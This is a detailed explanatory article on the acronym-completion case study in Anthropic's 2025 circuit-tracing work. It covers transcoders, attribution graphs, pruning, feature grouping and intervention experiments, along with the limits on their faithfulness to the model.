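# How a language model completes an acronym: the "NDAG" case study in Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing paper

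## The prompt, the model and how the graph is computed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behavior. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) liken recent work on language models to efforts in the 1990s to extract finite-state automata, simple rule-following machines, from recurrent networks. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a method for drawing a graph of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one predicted token. Anthropic published it on March 27, 2025, with a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, which applies the method to the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

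The methods paper's first worked example is an acronym, used mainly to teach the method. Ameisen and colleagues explain each part of the procedure as they need it for this prompt, then move on to a sports fact and a sum. For the acronym example they use 18L, a small 18-layer research model that has been pretrained to predict the next piece of text but not trained further to act as an assistant.

### The prompt

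The prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and 18L continues it with "DAG". Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. 18L's tokenizer has an unusual "Caps Lock" token, which signals that the letters after it are uppercase. The prompt therefore becomes eight tokens: "The", "National", "Digital", "Analytics", "Group", an opening parenthesis, Caps Lock and "n". The answer is the single token "dag", which Ameisen and colleagues write in capitals for ease of reading.

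The answer, "DAG", is a single token, so the model has to choose all three letters and their order in one prediction, leaving out the N that the prompt already supplies. This is harder than copying one initial at a time, which the model could have done if the tokenizer had split "DAG" into letters. The organization is also invented, so 18L is unlikely to be recalling a familiar abbreviation. It gives "dag" a probability of 0.992.

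### The parts of a transformer

18L is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, then keeps one running vector, the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added, and does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the vector at the last token position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

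Two kinds of component, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads, add to the stream. An MLP works within a single token position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are its neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix. Attention heads copy information between positions. In the acronym example, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "n", and only attention heads can move information there from the word "Digital", five positions earlier.

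Elhage and colleagues showed that a head does two separable jobs. Leaving out normalization, the output of a head at position *i* is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*. The numbers $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, which says how heavily position *i* reads from each position *j*. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes them by comparing the vectors at the two positions. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit (for "output" and "value"), and it determines what the head copies once the pattern is set. Computing the pattern is a nonlinear business. But hold the pattern fixed and the formula becomes linear in $x_j$: double the input and the output doubles. The graph method depends on this.

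### Why features and not neurons

Neurons make poor units for a graph because most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source implementation of the method, adds that neurons are often nonzero, which makes it hard to say when one is actively firing.

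The proposed replacement is the feature, a unit that a separate network learns. A feature is active on few tokens and is often easy for a person to label. One feature in the acronym example is active on "digital" and closely related words such as "digitize", and on little else. Another, which Ameisen and colleagues label "say 'dag'", is active on several different tokens that are each followed by "dag".

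The case against neurons is weaker now than it was in 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would account for subject-verb agreement in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score, and sets of neurons did as well as equally large sets of features from sparse autoencoders, an earlier kind of learned feature. This result doesn't show how easy each unit is to interpret. On 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only the strong neuron activations, which people can usually interpret, damaged the model's behavior considerably more than substituting learned features did. They still expected graphs built from raw neurons to yield plenty of insights.

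### The cross-layer transcoder

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a network that researchers train to imitate the MLPs of the original model. Each feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream there. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ gives the direction in the stream to which one feature responds. The dot product of that row and the stream is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU then sets every pre-activation below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders to remove weak false positives without shrinking the activations that matter.

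A feature writes to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, with a separate decoder for each. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all features at or below that layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

CLT features write to multiple layers because transformers tend to amplify the same information repeatedly from layer to layer. A transcoder confined to one layer needs a new copy of the feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, whereas the CLT had only features in layer 1. Writing across layers makes the graph much easier to read, but it can also hide a real sequence of steps if the original model works through one.

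Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first is the squared error between the CLT's estimates and the true MLP outputs $y^\ell$:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The second puts a price on active features:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left( c \cdot \| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \| \cdot a_i^{\ell} \right)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so past a certain point a stronger activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the penalty comes close to a count of active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon it levels off, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and having fewer active features. The penalty includes the decoder's length $\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty, without changing anything else, by shrinking every activation and enlarging every decoder to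 match. Neither loss measures whether the CLT reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original model.

The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, spread over 17 layers because 18L has no MLP in its first layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained it on about 3 billion tokens. On average, 88 features are active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error averages about 11.5% across layers.

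A harsher test replaces all the MLPs with the CLT at once and checks whether the hybrid's top prediction matches 18L's. It did for 50% of the test prompts. These were short sequences from the Pile, a public text collection, with its books left out. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to drop the "boring" ones, so the 50% describes moderately hard predictions and probably understates agreement on ordinary text. This filter would have excluded the acronym prompt, which 18L completes with 99.2% confidence.

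Other groups can now train such networks. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, does so for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with results close to those of the closed implementations.

### The local replacement model

The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time on hard tokens, which makes it a poor basis for explaining one particular answer. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones, so the CLT ends up processing inputs unlike any it saw in training. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt, including the acronym prompt.

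1. Run 18L on the eight tokens and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the output of every MLP. (Transformers rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it, and the denominator is the number they divide by.)
2. Put the CLT features in place of the MLPs.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values, so that nothing downstream can change them.
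4. At every token position and layer, subtract the CLT's output from the true MLP output and add the difference back in as a constant.

The resulting local replacement model matches 18L's internal activations and logits exactly on this prompt. This isn't evidence that the CLT is accurate, since step 4 would force a match even for a badly trained CLT. The local replacement model is simpler than 18L because its attention and normalization are linear, and the only nonlinearity left is the threshold on each feature. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Only experiments can show how far the two models diverge when someone perturbs them. That depends on mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement computes its output by the same steps as the original.

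### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- **Embedding nodes**, one for each token of the prompt.
- **Feature nodes**, one for each active feature at each position. A feature that is active on two tokens gets two nodes.
- **Error nodes**, for the constants from step 4. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so whatever comes from them has no explanation in the graph.
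- **Output nodes**, for the likeliest next tokens. The rule is to include enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. "DAG" covers it alone.

At an average of 88 active features per token, the eight-token prompt would give roughly 700 feature nodes. The graph can also have up to 136 error nodes, one for each of the 17 MLP layers at each of the eight positions.

An edge runs from a source node *s* to a target node *t* and measures the direct effect of one on the other. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ it is

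$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot w_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all linear routes from the source's decoders to the target's encoder. Each step of a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV matrix. No route runs through an MLP, because the features replace the MLPs and have their own nodes. Since a CLT feature writes to several layers, the weight also sums over every layer it writes to that comes before the target.

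To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a "Digital" feature at that word's position has an activation of 4, and its weight to a "say D_" feature, which promotes tokens with D in first place, is 0.5 at the final position. The edge is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. The weight could come from a single head that reads from "Digital" with an attention weight of 0.8 and whose OV circuit output matches the target's encoder with a strength of 0.625, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If all other inputs to "say D_" add 1, its pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, 2 + 1 = 3. With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU passes the 3 through unchanged, and it becomes the $a_s$ in every edge leading out of "say D_". Without the "Digital" feature, the pre-activation would be 1, and "say D_" would still be active at a third of the strength.

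Hanna and colleagues point out that these edges are exact, whereas earlier methods for finding circuits among features either estimated effects from gradients or removed features one at a time, which is slow. The edges are exact within the local replacement model, with attention frozen. Computing them takes one backward pass through the model for each target node, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to its most influential part and group features with similar roles into supernodes before interpreting it.

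## What the attribution graph showed

### From three words to one token

In the finished graph, 18L builds "DAG" out of three parts, one for each word whose initial it needs. Features at each word's position promote features at the last position, "n", and those promote the output. In the "say" labels that Ameisen and colleagues use, an underscore stands for any single letter. The main paths are:

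- "Digital" → "say D_" → "say DA_" → "say DAG" → output
- "Analytics" → "say _A" → "say DA_" → "say DAG" → output
- "Group" → features for saying G in last place → "say DAG" → output

The features for "Digital" are active at that word's position. Attention heads carry their output to the last position, where the heads' OV circuits write a weak signal for D as the first letter. The MLPs at that position then amplify the signal, and the graph represents this step as the "say D_" features. The features for "Analytics" lead to "say _A" in the same way, for A as the second letter. Both paths feed "say DA_", which feeds "say DAG". The features in "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" are all in layer 13 or later, so 18L puts the answer together in roughly the last third of its layers. This is what one would expect if the model were constructing the abbreviation rather than recalling it.

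The paths don't show how the model determines where the D goes in the acronym. Its position depends on where "Digital" appears in the group's name, and in "The Digital National Analytics Group" the D would come first. A feature that responds to the word "digital" in any context can't supply that information. It presumably comes from which words the attention heads attend to, but the graph takes attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them.

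Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. For example, the "Digital" features slightly raise the score of "DAG" through attention heads, with no further MLP in between. Cutting a word's path through the "say" features should therefore weaken the answer, but may not remove all of that word's influence.

Besides knowing the letters, the model has to recognize that an acronym belongs here and that its first letter has already been written. Two more sets of features have positive edges to the output, one active inside acronyms and the other on an N that starts an acronym. In the graph, "National" has very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, an effect the graph can't show.

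### Pruning

The raw graph has hundreds of nodes, far too many to read this way. Ameisen and colleagues cut it down by ranking nodes according to their total influence on the output, counting paths of any length.

The algorithm first replaces each edge by its absolute value and divides it by the sum of all edges into the same target. Each edge is now a share of the target's input, and the shares into any one node add up to 1. Call the matrix of these shares $A$. Its square $A^2$ holds the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the total influence of every node on every other:

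$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $B$ that lead to the output node are the ranking. (Where a prompt has several likely outputs, the algorithm averages over them by probability.)

In the previous section's invented example, a "Digital" feature supplied 2 of the 3 units of input to a "say D_" feature, a share of 2/3. Suppose this "say D_" feature supplies 30% of the input to a "say DAG" feature, which supplies half of the output's input. The influence along this path is 2/3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the "Digital" feature also has a direct edge to the output with a share of 0.05, and no other paths, its total influence is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

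Ranking features by direct edges alone would work poorly for this prompt, because the "Analytics" features act mostly through intermediate steps. On a sample of 20 prompts, total influence also predicted the effect of removing a feature better than direct edges did. However, ranking by total influence ignores signs, so a feature that pushes against "DAG" ranks as high as one that pushes equally hard for it.

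The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. These settings typically remove about 90% of a graph's nodes and 99.8% of its edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths in a graph that a person can still read.

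They illustrate the trade-off with a second acronym. The prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and prompt tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In a pruned graph, removed nodes also count as errors. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17. Halving the remaining graph lowers it by another 0.12, so the last cuts lose more completeness per node removed. At the default setting, the graph leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained.

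Completeness is also a lenient measure, because it gives partial credit to nodes whose input is only partly explained. The replacement score is stricter. It measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. On a prompt from a patent text, a graph with a completeness of 0.80 had a replacement score of 0.61.

Ameisen and colleagues give no completeness score for the NDAG graph, although the prompt is on their list of standard test cases. The closest comparison is the "SG" figures, which come from the same kind of task in the same model.

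They also chose not to score the simplified diagrams, saying that these often leave out "boring" but necessary parts. This omission matters more than the missing score for the pruned graph, because the three paths come from a simplified diagram. A different case gives some idea of how much such diagrams leave out. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports scores for a hand-made diagram of how Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram has 21 features in five groups and a completeness of 0.70. Its replacement score is 0.30, which means that less than a third of the influence from prompt to output runs through the features that the person picked.

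### Labels and supernodes

The features that survive pruning have no labels. To label one, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is most active, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbors in the graph. Features near the model's input and output are the easiest to label. Early layers have many input features, which respond to particular words, as the "Digital" features do, and late layers have many output features, such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but found human ones more reliable.

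Human labels can also be wrong. When the same researchers studied two-digit addition, they could check each feature against all 10,000 possible problems, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such complete list of cases exists for acronyms, so a label like "say D_" rests on text examples and connections, and some of the features behind it may do something narrower.

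The next step is to merge features into supernodes, the boxes of the diagram. Three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one because the only relevant fact for this prompt is that the word starts with D, and because all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The "say D_" supernode contains six features, and "say _A" contains one.

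Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed rule for grouping features. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They prefer groups whose members promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They also include features with several unrelated meanings if one of them fits the group. For example, the "Michael Jordan" group in their sports example includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

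Grouping features is useful because a single feature often contributes only part of a step. Someone who studied only one of the six "say D_" features would underestimate how much the model relies on promoting an initial D. A diagram that showed all six separately would also suggest six mechanisms when there may be only one.

There are six "say D_" features because large dictionaries tend to split a general concept into many specific features, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general "say 'during'" feature would have been active on all twelve, but no feature was, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. Similarly, 18L's CLT may activate a different set of "say D_" features for another title, which makes it hard to tell from one graph whether the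 model has a general procedure for acronyms. The number of features in a box also depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so having six features for the D and one for the A doesn't show that 18L does more computation for the D.

Grouping is also slow and subjective. Birardi and Paulo estimate that an experienced reader takes about two hours per prompt, and two careful people could group the same graph differently. Ameisen and colleagues didn't try to measure how coherent their groups are and left readers to judge from the interactive graph.

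### Attempts to automate the grouping

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their outputs to the residual stream and by their edges in the graph, but concluded that no automated method could produce the range of groupings they needed.

Birardi and Paulo, who first posted their work in November 2025, group features by how they behave on other prompts. A language model writes four or five short "probe" sentences about the concepts in the original prompt, and the method records where each feature is most active in them. Fixed rules name one feature in the Dallas example "Say (capital)" because on the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". In the original prompt it peaks on "is", so from that prompt alone it looks like a detector for "is".

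To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and boosted those for Texas, then checked whether Gemma-2-2B answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups, 38 with human-made groups for Texas, and none with randomly chosen features. The automatic groups therefore worked about as well as the human-made ones, but all the tests involved two-step factual questions. The rules would probably need changes for acronyms, because they identify "say" features by their peaks on common function words, while a "say D_" feature is active on a letter after a parenthesis.

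Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) describe a later, simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They gave GPT-5 mini written descriptions of the features and asked it to sort them into supernodes, which cost between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a group's description and ten text snippets, and had to pick the five on which a feature from the group was active. It was right 81.8% of the time for groups made by people and between 81.7% and 84.2% of the time for automatic groups. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97.

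Patel and colleagues also tried arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Acronyms may well be closer to arithmetic than to state capitals. "Say D_" and "say _A" differ only in the letter and its place in the acronym, so a label such as "letters in abbreviations" would fit both. The method also ignores each feature's position and layer, which a person tracing the NDAG graph would use constantly.

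### Other prompts, dictionaries and models

These findings concern one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., August 2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Likewise, the NDAG graph doesn't directly show how the model completes other acronyms. Ameisen and colleagues include a second graph, for "SG", but use it to illustrate pruning and don't describe its paths.

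The joint report offers some support from other models. Its contributors found features for the letters in a token, such as "begins with the letter A" or "contains the letter i", especially on prompts where spelling or sound matters, such as acronyms. These features often fit the task imperfectly. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", alongside a dedicated "-ent" feature. The model may combine several rough rules that together pick out an answer, or it may have one rule that the transcoder has split into pieces. The report doesn't settle which, and the same question applies to the six "say D_" features in 18L.

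Arora and colleagues, whose results on subject-verb agreement came up earlier, also traced the Dallas question without a learned dictionary, using the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match the ones in Anthropic's companion paper, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. So at least one result of this kind doesn't depend on a cross-layer transcoder or a particular model. However, the people who chose and sorted the neurons knew which groups the earlier work had found. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, automates describing and grouping the neurons.

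Arora and colleagues also criticize the original comparison with neurons, which kept only the strong activations. Ameisen and colleagues didn't report what their tracing method finds when it uses all the neurons. So it's unclear how much of the acronym's progression from "say D_" to "say DA_" to "say DAG" would appear in 18L's own neurons.

Another reason for caution is that the acronym is a teaching example, and authors naturally choose examples that work. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the published cases are successes. That estimate is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the rate for short prompts in 18L could be higher.

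Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph of an acronym in an open model, where outsiders could check it. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of its open-source tracing tools mentioned studies of multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), an earlier study of an open model, traces attention heads rather than features. By August 2025 people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and some may well be of acronyms.

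## What happened when features were suppressed

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches 18L on the unaltered prompt but may reach the same output by different steps. The three paths to "DAG" are therefore a hypothesis about 18L. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues altered the contributions of features inside 18L and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph implied.

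### Constrained patching

CLT features are awkward to edit because each one writes to many layers. Subtracting a feature's decoder vector from the residual stream at every layer while 18L runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature in layer 1 accounts for 1 unit of MLP output at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3. In 18L, the unit at layer 3 might exist only because the MLP there responds to the unit from layer 2. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 would then also remove the unit at layer 3, so subtracting 1 at layer 3 as well would take that layer's output to −1. Over many layers the excess can become large.

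Constrained patching avoids the problem by working out the altered MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run 18L on the normal prompt and record its MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose the features to alter, a range of layers and a steering factor $M$, which multiplies each feature's activation. A factor of 0 removes the feature and −1 reverses it.
3. At each layer in the range, swap the feature's original contribution for the multiplied one. For a single feature with activation $a$ and decoder $W_{dec}^{\ell}$ into layer $\ell$, the recorded output $y^\ell$ becomes

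$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a\, W_{dec}^{\ell}$$

4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let 18L continue from the last layer of the range, computing all later MLP outputs afresh. Attention patterns stay frozen.
5. Measure the new feature activations and the new logits.

In the example, removing the feature now sets the output at layer 3 to 1 − 1 = 0, so the edit counts once. The drawback is that no MLP inside the range can respond to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a change in a layer-3 feature can't alter the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, and the first MLP that can respond is at layer 6.

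Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range and so includes these knock-on effects. Because it repeatedly encodes and decodes features, errors can cascade. The researchers consider constrained patching better suited to checking edges.

### Reversing the supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues reversed one supernode at a time by multiplying the activation of every feature in it by −1, then measured the total activation of the other supernodes as a fraction of its original value. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. The activation of "Say DA_", which combines two letters, fell when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics".

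However, reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, although both lie on the main paths. Ameisen and colleagues explain that supernodes need different factors because they differ in how many features they have and how strong their outgoing edges are. "Say _A" has one feature, while "say D_" has six, and it affects the output indirectly, through "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" did affect the output at a factor of −5.

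The explanation is plausible for "say _A". For "say DA_", the paper offers only the general point about edge strength and doesn't report a stronger test. 18L may also have other ways to get the same letters, such as the direct edges from the words to the output, or this step may matter less than the graph suggests. A weak effect at −1 is consistent with all of these explanations.

### The choice of factor

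The example edge from the first section shows how much the factor can matter. A "Digital" feature supplied 2 units of input to a "say D_" feature, other inputs added 1, and the threshold was 0.5.

| Factor on "Digital" | Input to "say D_" | Activation of "say D_" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 |
| −5 | −10 + 1 = −9 | 0 |

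Removing "Digital" only weakens "say D_", while reversing it switches "say D_" off. A factor of −5 has no further effect on "say D_", but it changes the residual stream much more, so the input to 18L's neurons may be unlike anything they receive on real text.

Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative factors to change the model's output meaningfully, and they call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc". They suspect that their experiments capture only part of a mechanism even when the features do play the roles shown in the graph. For example, some of the signal from "Digital" may be in the CLT's reconstruction error, which editing a feature does not remove.

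This is a fair reason to set the feature below 0, but it changes what the test measures. Going from 2 to −2 units removes the feature's contribution and then adds an equal one in the opposite direction. A fall in the "DAG" logit therefore shows that 18L is sensitive to this direction in the stream, but is weaker evidence of how much 18L relies on the feature without intervention.

### The layer sweep

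In the graph, the "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected that, as they extended a patching range starting at layer 1, the effect on the "DAG" logit would level off before layer 13 and then shrink toward the last layer. They ran this sweep for each "Analytics" feature, with a large steering factor, and present it as an example of how researchers can use a graph to find the layers where a feature matters most.

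The method itself causes the decline, so the decline doesn't mean that 18L makes less use of "Analytics" in late layers. Once the range covers the layers of the "say" features, the method holds the MLP outputs there at values that still include those features' normal contributions. Altering "Analytics" can then no longer reduce those contributions, which leaves only its direct effect on the output. The layer where the decline begins is still informative, because the decline should have begun around layer 8 if separate features had turned the word into a letter there.

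### What the acronym tests can establish

When attention is frozen, an experiment will almost always confirm a direct edge, because the intervention acts through the same fixed linear weights that the edge measures. Agreement is certain if the patching range ends at the target's layer. The fall in "say D_" after reversing "Digital" is therefore only weak evidence that the graph is right.

Ameisen and colleagues also make this point and regard knock-on effects as the real test. If "Digital" excites "say D_", and "say D_" excites "say DA_", then reversing "Digital" should also lower "say DA_" and the output. These later changes depend on how 18L's own MLPs respond, so they might not have appeared. The result for "say DA_" is the best evidence in the acronym study that 18L combines separate letters.

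The procedure favored a positive result because Ameisen and colleagues chose, for each supernode, the end layer that suppressed the logit most, and the best of many ranges will usually look stronger than a typical one. They also altered whole groups of features at once, so the tests can't show which of the six "say D_" features matter or whether any single edge has the right strength. They call this degree of validation "very coarse" and write that ideally one could predict how altering any feature, at any layer, would affect any other.

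All the acronym experiments were suppressions, and it's easier to damage an answer than to produce a particular different one. In the same paper's addition study, though, reversing the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same logic would give 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the digits. Ameisen and colleagues don't report an equivalent test for the acronym, which would replace the "Digital" features with those for a word starting with R and check whether 18L writes "RAG".

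### Tests across many prompts

The researchers also ran broader checks that don't depend on hand-picked paths. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The patching range always ran from the feature's own layer to two layers after it. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 unrelated ones.

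This is stronger evidence than the acronym tests because the researchers fixed the range beforehand and tested individual features. The test is still somewhat lenient, because some pairs of features have direct edges, which the experiment is almost bound to confirm. The comparison also ignores signs, so a feature that raised another when it should have lowered it would count as a success.

A harder test compares the local replacement model with 18L as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and measured how the effects spread. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. In more detailed results for the largest CLT, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8.

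The errors then compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization caused the errors in size. In 18L, a large change to the stream also changes the number by which the model divides it, which limits the resulting values. The local replacement model keeps that number fixed, so it lacks this correction.

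This matters for the acronym because its paths span many layers. Features for particular words are most common in early layers, and the "say" features for "DAG" begin at layer 13. The graph's detailed predictions are much less reliable over that distance than over one or two layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the case studies worked better than one would expect from these figures. One likely reason is that the case studies mostly relied on the direction of an effect on a few groups of features, not its exact size.

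### How a transcoder can skip steps

The tests above can also miss a systematic error. In the Copenhagen example from the first section, the Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows neither step. If 18L does use these steps, the CLT reaches the right answer by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues give this as an example of how a CLT could be mechanistically unfaithful.

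Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the training loss encourages such shortcuts. They built a tiny network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

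The shortcut adds little to the sparsity penalty because the penalty uses the length of all a feature's decoders joined into one vector. Four decoders of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features with one such decoder each would have a total length of 4. The tanh function reduces the increase further, because the penalty on a strongly active feature is already close to its maximum. The CLT for 18L used this same penalty.

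Lange and colleagues found signs of the bias in real models too. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also traced how Gemma-2-2B recites the word "sell" in the MIT software license. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. In a made-up license, the same change pushed the model toward other participles, such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT graph had no such general features and looked like pure memorization. Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, and Lange and colleagues accept that the per-layer graph could be the wrong one.

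For the acronym, this bias makes missing steps a greater concern than invented ones. The graph shows several late steps, from "say _A" to "say DA_" to "say DAG", so the CLT didn't collapse the whole computation into early layers. But the graph goes straight from the "Analytics" features to "say _A". 18L might first form a more general feature, such as "begins with the letter A", which the CLT might skip. Reversing the "Analytics" features would suppress the answer with or without this step, so this test can't distinguish the two cases. The layer sweep might not reveal the gap either, because the decoders of the "Analytics" features would already include the skipped step's output.

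### Other evidence on faithfulness

A transcoder can also be unfaithful without skipping layers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a single layer that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the layer treats that point like any other. The transcoder learned this shortcut because one special feature can replace three ordinary ones. Adding a penalty for differences between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's removed the false feature. A Jacobian is the matrix of how each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah calls the note very preliminary. An invented name like the National Digital Analytics Group is unlikely to have its own memorized feature, but common phrases could.

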